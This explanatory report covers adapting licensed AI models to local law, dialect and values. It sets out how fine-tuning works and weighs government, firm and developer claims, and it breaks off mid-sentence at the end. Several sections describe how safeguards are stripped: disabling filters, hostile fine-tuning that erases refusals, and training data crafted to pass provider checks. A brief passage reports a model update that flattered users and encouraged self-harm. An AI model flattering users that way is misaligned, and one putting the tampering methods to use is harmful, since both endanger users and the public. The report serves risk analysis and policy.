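# Adapting licensed AI models to local law and values while keeping their safeguards resistant to removal

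## How fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour and safeguards

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Building one of the most capable models now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, and only a few countries have companies that can do it. Governments and firms elsewhere license a model from the organisation that trained it or download one whose makers have published it. Many want to alter it first so that it speaks the local dialect, follows local law and respects local custom. This is called localisation. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes governments asking for "sovereign AI they can build with us", which is more than a translated chatbot. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in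 talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported work on a ChatGPT tuned for one such customer, the government of the United Arab Emirates.

One common way to localise a model is to train it further. This can also erode the safeguards that stop the model from giving harmful help, even when nobody intends it to.

### Where a model's manners come from

A model is a large network of simple computing units. It consists mostly of weights, which are numbers that set how strongly one unit affects the next. The leading models have more than a trillion weights, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines. The weights are useless until pretraining, the expensive first stage of training, which runs tens of trillions of fragments of text through the network and adjusts the weights when the network mispredicts the next fragment.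 This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage.

Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since both follow questions on the internet. A second stage, post-training, turns it into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good responses to imitate (supervised fine-tuning), and they reward outputs that people prefer and penalise the rest (reinforcement learning). The assistant's tone, apparent values and refusals come largely from this stage. Developers teach a model to decline a request for a nerve agent in much the same way as they teach it to be polite, not by installing a list of forbidden subjects in the weights.

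*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) compares two kinds of training in Hausa, a West African language. Supervised fine-tuning made the model's refusals more fluent. After training on the better data alone, 32% of its responses to harmful prompts reached high or medium quality, and 45% did after training on a larger, mixed set. The researchers then added preference training, which presents two responses to a request and widens the gap between the preferred one and the other. This made the model better at judging when to refuse. The rate of wrongful refusals of harmless requests fell to 0.11, and the model still refused every harmful prompt in the test. Its Hausa did not improve, because preference training rewards only the preference between two responses, not the quality of either. Similar training procedures shaped both the model's language and its refusals,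 and both are stored in the same weights.

### What one step of fine-tuning does

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Each example pairs a prompt, x, with a desired response, y. The software computes how probable the current weights make each successive word of y, given x and the words before it. It then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would make y more or less probable, and moves the weight a little in the helpful direction. After many thousands of these small moves, the model produces responses like those in the examples. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the goal as follows, with Φ standing for all the weights together:

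maximise over Φ: the sum, over all pairs (x, y) and all positions t in y, of log P_Φ(y_t | x, y_<t)

The formula has room for prompts, responses and weights, and for nothing else.

Updating every weight in a very large model takes a great deal of memory and produces a second full-sized model to store. Hu and colleagues introduced low-rank adaptation, which reduces both burdens by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small add-on called an adapter. For example, a square table of weights, W, with 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns (the width of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020) holds about 151 million numbers. Instead of changing W, the method trains two thin tables, B with 12,288 rows and, say, 4 columns, and A with 4 rows and 12,288 columns. Together they hold 98,304 numbers. The model then computes with W + BA in place of W. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical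 to the original when training begins.

Hu and colleagues adapted only some of GPT-3's tables of weights and cut the file for each adaptation of the whole model from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. An operator can merge an adapter into the weights permanently, or subtract it and add another. A host could keep one copy of a model and a separate adapter for each country it serves.

Thinking Machines found that adapters, the cheaper method, matched full fine-tuning on the small and medium-sized data sets common in post-training, but fell behind when the data outgrew the adapter's capacity. In reinforcement learning, even the smallest possible adapter matched full fine-tuning. The company estimated that one training run on mathematics problems gave the model about 320,000 bits of information to absorb, while the smallest adapter for that model had 3 million parameters in which to store them. The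 experiments tested mathematics and instruction-following, not refusals, but they suggest that changing a model's behaviour takes few resources compared with building the model.

Some evidence also suggests that the changes fine-tuning makes are mostly superficial. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath, and that a little more fine-tuning brings those abilities back. If a refusal is such a wrapper, the model still has the dangerous knowledge.

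### Three kinds of safeguard, and who can reach them

A safeguard is anything that keeps a model from giving harmful help. Trained refusals are the most familiar kind.

Another kind of safeguard limits the model's knowledge of dangerous subjects. A developer can remove dangerous material from the pretraining data so that the model never learns it, or try to suppress the knowledge afterwards, which is called unlearning. Developers can easily combine this kind of safeguard with refusal training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that before OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, a model whose weights anyone may download, it trained the model to refuse unsafe requests and also filtered the pretraining data, especially for hazardous biology.

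The remaining kind of safeguard is the filter, a separate classifier outside the model's weights that screens inputs and outputs and blocks what looks dangerous. The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) has two stages. The first uses a detector that reads the model's internal activity and uses very little compute. The second combines that detector with a separate classifier. Whoever hosts the model has to run these filters alongside it.

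A party that holds the weights can undermine all three safeguards, though the effort differs enormously. It can disable filters simply by not running them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls this trivial for anyone with access to the model. Removing refusals takes some fine-tuning, but often not much. O'Brien and colleagues report that safeguards added in post-training have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning.

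Safeguards last far longer when the model has never learned the dangerous material. The same team trained models of 6.9 billion weights on data without the dangerous biology, and these resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million fragments of biothreat-related text. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject instead of uncovering what it already knows. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. Filtering also protects only against harms that depend on specialist knowledge. Casper and colleagues read the evidence so far as showing that filtering out a whole scientific domain gives durable protection, while filtering for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity, does not. This matters for localisation because some of the worst things a state might ask of a model, such as help with persecuting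 a minority, need no such knowledge. They add that fine-tuning can undo any safeguard given enough data and steps, so the practical aim is to make removal difficult.

Customers who do not hold the weights have less control over the safeguards. Someone who uses a model through the developer's servers can try to trick it with prompts but cannot switch off the filter. Some developers also sell a fine-tuning service, in which the customer supplies the examples and the developer runs the training. The customer can then change the model's refusals, but the developer still controls the filter and can inspect the examples first. However, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *TamperBench* that attackers can craft training data that passes the provider's checks and still produces a harmful model.

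The location of the servers does not determine who controls a model's weights. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, Abu Dhabi's first government pilot with OpenAI's models runs in data centres inside the UAE, but through OpenAI's own local service. Anyone assessing such a deal should ask who can copy, retrain or replace the weights, because that is better evidence of control than where the data centres are.

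### Why lawful training and tampering look the same

Suppose a ministry wants a model to answer tenancy questions in Emirati Arabic, according to Emirati law. The ministry trains it on tenants' questions, each paired with a sound answer in dialect. Before this training, the model answers such questions half the time and declines the other half. It almost always declines to help make a nerve agent.

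A toy version of the model shows what can go wrong. It answers a request with probability 1/(1 + e^−s) and otherwise declines. The score s is the sum of a general weight, shared by all requests, and a weight for the request's subject. The general and tenancy weights start at 0 and the nerve-agent weight starts at −4, so the model initially answers 50% of tenancy questions and about 2% of requests for a nerve agent.

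Suppose we now train the model on the tenancy pairs alone until the tenancy score reaches 4. Each step raises the general weight and the tenancy weight by the same amount, because both contribute equally to the score. Both weights are then 2, and the model answers 98% of tenancy questions, as the ministry wanted. The nerve-agent weight is still −4, but the general weight also counts towards the score for a nerve-agent request, which is now 2 − 4 = −2. The model therefore answers about 12% of these requests, even though no training example mentioned weapons.

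*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports that even ordinary, harmless data sets can weaken a model's safeguards when used for fine-tuning, though less than harmful ones do. The size of the effect has to be measured, because models spread their behaviour over billions of weights in ways nobody has fully mapped. A given adaptation may weaken the safeguards very little.

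A hostile party would take a more direct route and add nerve-agent requests, with compliant answers, to the training set. The software would process them exactly as it processed the tenancy questions, making each given response more probable after its prompt. Whether an example is lawful depends on a statute, a contract and somebody's purpose, none of which appears in the training formula. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise notes that people can adapt published weights for minority languages and other local needs, and that others can strip out the safeguards "by the same mechanism". Researchers call both cases tampering when the safeguards end up weaker. Hossain and colleagues separate accidental from malicious tampering by the person's intent, which a contract or court can reasonably consider but which is not an input to training.

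Forbidding any reduction in refusals would not solve the problem either. The Hausa researchers were right to reduce refusals, because the model had been turning away harmless requests, and the ministry's tenancy project needs fewer refusals too. A careful operator can protect the refusals that should remain by adding weapons requests with proper refusals to the training set, which in the toy model pushes the nerve-agent weight further down. But a careless or hostile operator will leave those examples out. Some researchers are therefore using tamper-resistant training to try to build resistance into the weights before the operator fine-tunes the model.

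### What each party stands to lose

The developer trained the original model and sets its default behaviour. Its greatest risk is losing control of the model after release. In April 2025 outside evaluators found that an update to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI hosted itself, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. It cannot do the same with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, before release, the company fine-tuned the model as an attacker might and judged that the result stayed below its "High" danger threshold in biology and cyberattacks.

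Fine-tuning could also break the developer's public promises. OpenAI has set red lines, which are behaviours that no customer may switch on in any deployment. They cover mass surveillance, persecution and weapons of mass destruction. A customer able to retrain the weights without OpenAI's knowledge could cross any of them. But a government that OpenAI turns away can download one of the best open-weight models instead, and these trail the best closed models by less than a year.

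The deploying party is the state or firm that runs the model for its own users, or has someone else run it. If it doesn't localise the model, the model may misstate local law or use the local language badly, but localising it may mean unknowingly giving the public a weakened model. A deploying party that relies on the developer's servers also depends on a foreign company for every later change, while one that downloads the weights gains independence but takes on any flaws in them.

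Users have the least say. For ChatGPT and the other products it offers directly to consumers, OpenAI promises that localisation may change language and tone but not the substance or balance of the facts, and that each response will disclose what the law required it to omit. It does not extend those two promises to a service that a government builds on the same model and runs under its own name, although its red lines still apply there. One person who worked on the Emirati project told Albergotti that the UAE hopes the chatbot will take a political line consistent with the monarchy's. Users of such a service could get an inaccurate picture of their own country and have no way of telling. If the model's refusals to help with weapons are removed, people who have never used it could also be harmed.

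Who, then, may change what, and can anyone build a model that allows some changes and resists others?

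## Deciding whether a requested change is legitimate

Imagine a ministry of digital affairs in a country that cannot train a frontier model itself. It wants to license one from a foreign developer for a chatbot that citizens and civil servants will use, and it asks for five changes:

1. Dialect: the model should write as local people do and use local terms.
2. Legal advice: it should state national law correctly when people ask about tenancy, tax or marriage.
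3. Omission: it should leave out material that the country's speech law bans.
4. Political line: it should present the government's position on contested matters as fact.
5. Weapons: in a separate copy for a defence laboratory, it should stop refusing questions on weapons.

Most developers would accept the dialect request at once and balk at the weapons request. But a developer that refuses a government's request owes it a reason, and that reason should also apply to a friendlier government that asks for the same thing.

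### The state's case

A service has to obey the law of the country where it operates. Foreign banks and broadcasters accept this, and it is hard to see why a chatbot that gives tax advice should be exempt. Democracies also differ over speech. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany but protected in the United States, so a model with a single policy for both countries follows one country's approach over the other's.

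The state can also argue that nobody elected the developer. The staff who write a model's default rules answer to managers, investors and another country's law. Citizens of a democracy who dislike their speech law can vote for people who will change it, but they have no vote over a foreign company's rules. Citizens of a dictatorship cannot vote out their government either, which weakens its claim to speak for them but does not give the company a claim to do so.

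The defaults are not neutral either. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates five OpenAI GPT models against the Integrated Values Surveys, which put the same questions to representative samples in many countries. Researchers use the answers to place each country on a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression. All five models landed near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries, far from much of the Global South. Telling the later versions which nationality to answer as brought them closer to 71–81% of countries, but it did not help for the rest, and the Western default never fully disappeared.

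The reliability of such a map is uncertain because its coordinates come from only ten survey items. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) rebuilt it with the 88 countries that had complete data and tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the ten items under many differently worded instructions. If a model's position changes with the wording, that position is weak evidence of its values. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compared four models, including GPT-5.4, with the full spread of human answers in each country, using 101 World Values Survey questions, seven languages and 13 country settings. A ministry that thinks a model misrepresents its people could commission a similar measurement of the model it plans to license, because the older GPT results may not apply to a current model.

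Surveys also reveal a gap in the state's argument. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compared models with respondents to the European Social Survey from 29 European countries and Israel, accounting for social background as well as nationality. It also questions whether surveys can compare values accurately across cultures at all. If a model serving Nigeria leans towards Norwegian views, the remedy is to move it towards what Nigerians think, including where they disagree with one another, rather than towards what a Nigerian ministry thinks. The evidence of skew supports the dialect request and perhaps some of the omission request, but gives very little support to the political-line request.

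The state's need for a say over a licensed model is real, though, because even Russia cannot keep up with the largest US technology companies. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) puts the combined AI hardware budget of all Russian companies at $1.5–2.5 billion, against at least $635 billion in projected capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in 2026. Yandex, the Russian search company, started its latest language model from the weights of Qwen, an open-weight model by China's Alibaba, and said that starting from scratch would have taken about ten times as long. A smaller country that gets no say over a licensed model must accept someone else's defaults or adapt an open-weight model on its own.

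### What Chinese and Russian law demand

China's central government wrote local values into its AI rules early, in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which apply to services that generate content for the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires providers to uphold the Core Socialist Values, an official list that includes patriotism and, nominally, democracy and freedom. It bans incitement to subversion, terrorism and ethnic hatred, as well as content that harms "the nation's image". Under Article 14, a provider that finds illegal content must stop it, correct the problem by means such as fine-tuning the model, and report to the authorities. Article 20 lets the authorities take technical measures against foreign services that break the rules.

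The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in effect since November 2025, sets numerical requirements for these duties. It lists 31 types of risk. Eight come under socialist values and nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest are mostly commercial wrongs and violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and breach of privacy. Providers should build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's sampled output must be free of all 31 risks.

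The standard also limits refusals. Models must decline questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to draw out illegal content, and "all other questions shall be answered". To check this, providers should keep at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The second set has to cover China's political system, beliefs, history and ethnic groups, so a model cannot pass by declining every question about China, though passing does not show that its answers are candid. The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that the authorities can enforce the stricter provisions, given how fast Chinese companies release models.

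Much of what the Chinese authorities police under these rules would be uncontroversial elsewhere. *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, describes a campaign that removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and targeted AI-made falsehoods, impersonation and material harmful to minors. A developer that agreed to "comply with Chinese law" would be accepting these restrictions along with the ban on harming the nation's image. It can accept some restrictions and refuse others only if it considers each one separately.

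Russia's law relies mainly on rewards. President Putin signed Federal Law No. 243-FZ on 26 July 2026, and its general provisions took effect on 1 September. It covers "large foundation models", which are general-purpose models with at least 1 billion parameters, a low threshold. It creates two privileged categories, "sovereign" and "national" models. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the conditions for each. Both require a Russian-controlled company to develop the model and use Russian-owned data centres in Russia, and the model must pass a check against Russian legislation and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". A sovereign model must also be Russian at every stage, and its developer must be able to reproduce the whole process, including training. A national model may use foreign components under an open-source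 licence. The draft by-laws would also require developers to train national models in Russia, according to CNews' *Минцифры предложило правила для развития ИИ в России* (2026).

Developers with either status qualify for state support. Thotahewage and Tarasenko explain in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (2026) that the law does not ban foreign models, but from March 2027 the government may name cases in which only sovereign or national models are allowed. State information systems are the most likely cases. SL Legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) adds that models already in use in those sectors on 1 March 2027 may stay until September 2032 if the data remain in Russia, and that the authorities had not yet set any penalties.

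The values check matters most for localisation, and it is unfinished. Kuteynikov and Popovets (2026), in *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability*, note that the law sets no procedure for it. The values come from a presidential decree, which officials plan to turn into a benchmark. An earlier draft of the law had its own list, which T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt* reproduces and which runs from "human rights and freedoms" to "the priority of the spiritual over the material". Nobody could derive a model's answer to a question about, say, conscription from such a list, so whoever writes the benchmark's reference answers will decide what the values mean.

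In August, the design of Russia's test of AI models' values was still in dispute. Meduza's *Yandex reportedly developed a test to measure AI's 'spiritual and moral values'* (2026) relays a newspaper report that Yandex, whose own models could face the test, had proposed the concept for it. The Federal Security Service wanted to keep the questions secret so that developers could not train models to them, but companies objected that this would slow them down. The November draft rules largely follow the companies' position. According to TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026), an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences would run the test at public expense. It would have unlimited access to the model's programming interface and use other neural networks to help score the answers. The institute would publish the questions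 and update them no more than once a year, so a developer could fine-tune a model on the published questions and pass without changing its other answers.

TV Rain also quotes Putin's reason for the check, that a model trained on "alien values" imperceptibly passes them on to its users. This is the argument from cultural skew again. It isn't false just because a censoring government uses it, but that use shows that the argument gives little guidance on which values should replace the alien ones.

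### A firm's narrower claim

If a private bank makes the same five requests, its claim rests on the laws that bind it and the contract it has signed, since it has no territory or voters.

The contract is enough to justify many changes. A bank may decide that its chatbot speaks in dialect, discusses only banking and never recommends a competitor, because customers know whose chatbot it is and can switch banks. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) treats an organisation's own decision policy as a legitimate target for steering a model. In one of the domains it tested, however, models that differed greatly in how well they followed that policy were about equally accurate in their final answers. A bank that checks only whether its model approves the right loans may therefore not know which policy the model is applying.

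But two companies cannot agree to mislead a third party. A bank that wants its model to present a government's political line as fact has no public authority to invoke, and its customers never agreed to this. Its only possible justification is that the law requires it. The developer should then ask which provision does so, because firms often do more than the law requires. The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* notes that the Russian statute contains no list of forbidden prompts, and predicts that developers will go further than they must, to be safe, by refusing more requests or defaulting to official terminology. Article 2 of China's *Interim Measures* exempts companies and research institutions that use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a Shanghai hospital that wants political filtering in a tool for its own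 doctors cannot truthfully say that the measures require it.

### The developer's case

No general rule obliges developers to sell. Since a developer can decline a customer for commercial reasons, it should presumably be able to decline for moral reasons too.

An AI developer's moral reasons for refusing a change begin with human rights. Under the United Nations' 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should respect those rights wherever they operate, whether or not the local state does, and look for ways to honour them when national law conflicts. The principles are not binding law, but many large companies say they follow them. The Atlantic Council warns that an authoritarian buyer could have a model suppress opposition content, describe protests as security threats or flag users who ask sensitive questions.

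A country's parliament can consent to risks on behalf of its own citizens, but not on behalf of people in other countries. If a defence laboratory's copy of the model leaks, or helps to design a pathogen that escapes, the victims may live in countries that had no part in the decision. This is the developer's best reason to refuse the weapons request, and it does not require judging whose values are better.

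A developer has some responsibility for what strangers do with a general-purpose model it publishes. It has much more if it deliberately trains away a refusal at a customer's request, because it has made a particular harm easier and knows for whom. It also knows more than the ministry about what the model can do without its refusals. OpenAI's red lines reflect this kind of reasoning.

The state can fairly object to appeals to human rights because the treaties are short and general. For example, they permit limits on speech to protect public morals without saying what those morals are. Somebody has to fill in the detail, and a company that does so may end up presenting its own opinions as human rights. Even the draft Russian list includes human rights. Since each side can invoke them, doing so isn't enough to show whether a requested change is legitimate.

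The developer can meet this objection only by giving up some discretion. It can rely on outside interpretations of human rights law, such as those of the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights. It can also publish its reasons and apply them to its home government, which may make similar requests, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use has shown. The Committee holds that limits on speech to protect morals must rest on principles that do not come from a single tradition. This counts equally against a ministry enforcing one religion's taboos and a developer enforcing the social norms of northern California.

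### Five tests

Domestic legality comes first because it is the easiest to check. The developer asks the ministry which legal provision it is relying on, whether that provision is in force and applies to this service, and whether it requires the change or only permits it. A minister's preference is not a legal requirement, and neither is a condition for an optional status. For example, a developer that does not want Russia's "national" label does not need to pass the values check.

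The next test comes from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with more than 170 member states. It protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". Its third paragraph allows a state to limit that freedom if the limit meets three conditions:

- The law must provide for it. The Human Rights Committee explained in 2011 that such a law has to be public, precise enough for people to know how to behave, and not so loose that officials can apply it as they please.
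- It must serve one of the listed aims, which are the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health and public morals.
- It must be necessary for that aim and proportionate to it, so a state should choose the least intrusive means that works.

The covenant binds only the states that have ratified it, not companies. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it. A developer can still use the three conditions as a checklist, and they suit AI well because somebody has to decide, for each fine-tuning example, whether the model should answer. If the law bans publishing the name of a child victim, the examples are easy to label. But under a ban on harming the nation's image, the people labelling them have to make up the rule as they go, which is the discretion that the first condition is meant to prevent.

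To test for harm outside the jurisdiction, the developer asks who abroad could suffer, including exiles and neighbours, and whether people in other countries will use the adapted model. The Russian law, for instance, lists promotion abroad among its aims, so answers adapted for Russia may reach people elsewhere. Disclosure means telling users that somebody has adapted the model, who asked for the change, and when a particular answer leaves something out. The Chinese standard calls for providers to publish the limitations of the service and a summary of its models, but its transparency clause doesn't require notices on individual answers. Reversibility depends on whether the developer can withdraw the change and whether anyone can undo the harm it did in the meantime.

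The table applies all five tests to the ministry's requests.

| Request | Domestic law | Article 19(3) | Harm abroad | Disclosure | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect | Passes | No limit on speech | None likely | Easy | Good |
| Legal advice | Passes | No limit on speech | Little | Easy: cite the law and its date | Good, but bad advice may already have cost someone a home |
| Omission | Passes if a statute covers the material | Decides the matter, item by item | Some, if the model travels | Possible unless the law forbids it | Good |
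| Political line | May pass | Fits poorly | Some, in disputes with other states | Fails | The setting is reversible; beliefs are less so |
| Weapons | May pass | No limit on speech | Fails | The laboratory knows; those at risk do not | Poor |

Even the easy requests can cause problems. Local terms include the names of disputed islands and wars, so the dialect request can bring in part of the political line unnoticed. The ministry should supply its glossary, and the developer should read it. For the legal-advice request, the model must not present what the law provides as what is right, or present the ministry's preferred reading of a statute as the law when the courts have read it differently.

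### Where the tests disagree

The tests give the most conflicting results for the weapons request. It may be lawful, since defence is a core function of the state. It also doesn't conflict with Article 19, because it removes a limit on the model's speech. The most developed human-rights test therefore gives no reason to refuse the most dangerous of the five requests, and a developer that reviewed requests only for censorship would approve it. The only objections to it are harm abroad and irreversibility.

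The developer can also use those two tests to narrow the request. A laboratory that maintains artillery shells or designs nerve-agent detectors needs answers that a cautious model may refuse to give. The treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons allow protective work. The developer could let named staff ask about a list of such topics on servers it controls, while keeping every refusal on making weapons of mass destruction. It should not hand over weights with the refusals removed, because it could never get those weights back.

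The political-line request fails only one test outright. It may be lawful, it need not cause any deaths, and the developer can delete the change in seconds if the ministry makes it through an instruction. Article 19 is also a poor fit, because its three conditions govern limits on speech and here the government wants to add speech, which it is entitled to do. The problem is that the ministry wants the chatbot to present the government's position as fact. If the chatbot says "the government's position is that the border runs along the river", users can weigh the claim. Disclosure would therefore fix the problem, but it would also turn the request into a different one, which the developer could grant. A ministry that rejects the labelled version has shown that it wanted to deceive users.

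The omission request can bring national law into conflict with the covenant. Suppose a valid statute makes it a crime to insult the president. The Human Rights Committee holds that heads of state are legitimately open to criticism, so the ban probably fails the necessity condition. A developer must then either help suppress criticism that is lawful under the covenant or break the law of the country it serves. It could leave the market, but that would also deprive the public of the dialect and the legal advice. A tolerable middle course is to omit only what the statute clearly covers, only for users in that country, and to tell them that something is missing. If the law forbids even that notice, as some laws do, the omission becomes concealment, and the case for refusing is about as strong as it is for the political line.

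A developer should not decide by counting the tests a request passes, because a request can pass most of them and still be indefensible. A service inside the country must be legal there, but legality alone never justifies a request. The developer should refuse any request that carries the prospect of grave harm abroad or would make the service deceive the public, whatever other tests it passes. The easier a change is to reverse, the more doubt the developer can accept when granting it. On this reading, it should grant the dialect and legal-advice requests, judge each item in the omission request separately, and refuse the other two in their current form. After making the changes it grants, it should test whether they have weakened the model's safeguards.

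A refusal may achieve little if the ministry can use an open-weight model instead, as Yandex did. That is a reason for a developer to think hard before publishing weights, and perhaps to offer the labelled alternative rather than simply refuse, but it doesn't make the original request legitimate.

### One balanced model or many steerable ones

Individual requests raise a broader design choice for the developer, who could offer the whole world one model that gives a fair account of every disagreement, or a model that each customer steers towards its own outlook. Researchers discuss this as pluralistic alignment. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes three versions of it. An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the "Overton window" of publicly acceptable opinions, presents all the reasonable views on a subject. A steerable model takes on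 a particular perspective when the context calls for it. A distributional model gives answers in roughly the proportions found in a population.

Suppose that 55% of a country's adults want to keep conscription, 35% want to abolish it and 10% would replace it with civilian service. The Overton model describes all three positions in every answer. The steerable model, told to speak for the supporters, argues for conscription. The distributional model, asked 100 times, argues for keeping it about 55 times and for abolishing it about 35 times. That may suit a simulated opinion poll, but it poorly serves a citizen who asks once and hears one view with no hint of the others. It also makes no sense for questions of fact. If 55% of people believed that a rigged election was clean, the model would say it was clean in about 55% of its answers.

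Steering suits the dialect request and most of what a firm may reasonably want. But a model can be steered towards a propagandist's views as closely as towards a cultural minority's, and the political-line request is also a request for steering, even if it isn't called that. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore considers whose judgments define success, as well as how a model should respond to disagreement, and distinguishes the whole population, a country or region, and a subgroup. All three use people's measured views as the reference, and none uses a government's platform.

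The balanced model also has a weakness, because somebody must decide which views are reasonable. A view that is respectable in one country, on blasphemy for instance, may be unacceptable in another. If the developer sets one range of reasonable views for every country, the state can again object that unelected foreigners are making the decision. Computing requirements are less of an obstacle. An earlier system by Feng and colleagues had a large model consult several community-specific models and needed a further model to merge their views, whereas *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trained a single small model to produce several perspectives.

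*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* identifies Overton pluralism conditioned on a group as a combination that few researchers have explored. For the ministry's chatbot, this would mean a model that presents the range of views reasonable people in that country hold, in their dialect and with their law correctly stated. It would address the complaint about cultural skew without making the ministry the judge of its citizens' opinions. The range would have to come from surveys that the ministry does not control and that sample minorities properly. Where people are afraid to answer pollsters honestly, it could be much too narrow.

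## Choosing between instructions, filters and training

Once a developer has agreed to a change, the method of making it matters almost as much as the change itself. A ministry could get answers in the local dialect by writing one sentence of instructions or by retraining a copy of the model's weights in its own data centre. Citizens might see much the same answers either way, but the developer can read and delete an instruction, whereas it may never find out what else the ministry changed in a private copy.

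### Six ways to change a model's answers

The lightest method is a system instruction, a text that the operator places ahead of every conversation without changing the model's weights. The model processes it together with the user's message, and post-training has taught the model to give the operator's text more authority. An instruction can set the language, tone and subject, and can tell the model to take a side. It cannot supply much knowledge, because everything has to fit in the text, and users sometimes persuade a model to ignore its instructions.

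Retrieval is better for knowledge. The operator splits its documents, such as the tenancy code and the tax guide, into short passages, and software converts each passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. When a citizen asks about a deposit, the software converts the question too, finds the passages with the closest numbers and adds them to the prompt. The model can then answer from the current text and cite the article. If parliament amends the law, the ministry replaces a file. The software sometimes fetches the wrong passage or an outdated one, but the citation gives the user a chance to notice.

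An operator can also add its own input and output filters to the developer's. These can block an answer, or replace it with a notice, in one country and not in others, but they cannot improve the model's Arabic.

The other three methods change the weights or hand them over. In the first, the developer gathers the examples, fine-tunes the model, tests it and hosts the result. Albergotti reported that OpenAI adapts ChatGPT for local markets this way because repeating the original training would cost too much. A person familiar with the technique said that, for dialects, subtle adjustments make better use of language samples already in the pretraining data. If so, the method should work less well for a dialect that rarely appears in those data.

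Alternatively, the customer can write the examples and use the developer's fine-tuning service, in which case the developer no longer chooses what the model learns.

Finally, the customer can run the weights in its own data centre. *Introducing OpenAI for Countries* (OpenAI, 2025) offered governments local data centres and a customised ChatGPT for their citizens. But OpenAI's security terms for these projects bar anyone from accessing its models without its direct approval, so a government that signs up gets local computing without a copy of the weights to use as it likes. OpenAI also assesses the risks before each deployment of a new model, since some models may be too dangerous for some locations.

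| Route | What it can change | Who can see and undo it | Main costs | Do the developer's safeguards stay in force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Language, tone, topics, stance | Operator and host can read and delete them; users usually cannot see them | Staff time; computing for the extra text | Yes |
| Retrieval of local documents | Facts and sources the model draws on | Operator can replace a file; users can check citations | Keeping documents current; computing for the extra text | Yes |
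| Input and output filters | What gets through | Operator can switch them off; users know only if they get a notice | Building and testing; a check on every message | Yes, if the new filters only add to them |
| Fine-tuning by the developer | Fluency, habits, refusals, stance | Developer can restore the old version; nobody can read the change in the weights | Examples, training and a new round of safety tests | Filters do; refusals need retesting |
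| Fine-tuning by the customer on the developer's service | The same, with the customer's examples | Both can see the examples; developer can withdraw the model | Examples, training fees and the provider's checks | Filters do; refusals are at greater risk |
| Weights in the customer's data centre | Anything training can change | Customer alone; developer cannot recall a copy | Chips, engineers, security and the customer's own filters | Only if the customer keeps them |

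The rows are ordered by how much control the developer gives up, not by how much harm a change can do. One line of instructions can make a chatbot present a government's position as fact while leaving every safeguard against weapons in place. A developer that worries only about losing its weights could therefore approve the political-line request without noticing a problem.

Instructions and retrieval add a small cost to every question, while training costs a lot at the start. Suppose the instructions and retrieved text add 4,000 tokens (fragments of words) to each question, the host charges $1 per million tokens, and citizens ask 10 million questions a year. The extra text would cost $40,000 a year. Fine-tuning could remove some of it, but the ministry would have to pay people to write and check examples, and the developer would have to test the model again. If the law changed every few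 months, the training examples would have to change too. These prices are invented, but a ministry can substitute its own.

### OpenAI's two sets of promises

OpenAI's localisation policy, published on 6 February 2026, sets red lines for every deployment, including those for governments. They rule out helping with severe harms, including violence, terrorism, and the weapons, persecution and surveillance mentioned earlier. OpenAI also says it will not allow anyone to use its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", for undermining human autonomy or for eroding participation in civic life. It also commits to protecting people's privacy when they use AI.

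OpenAI makes further promises for products that it provides directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT:

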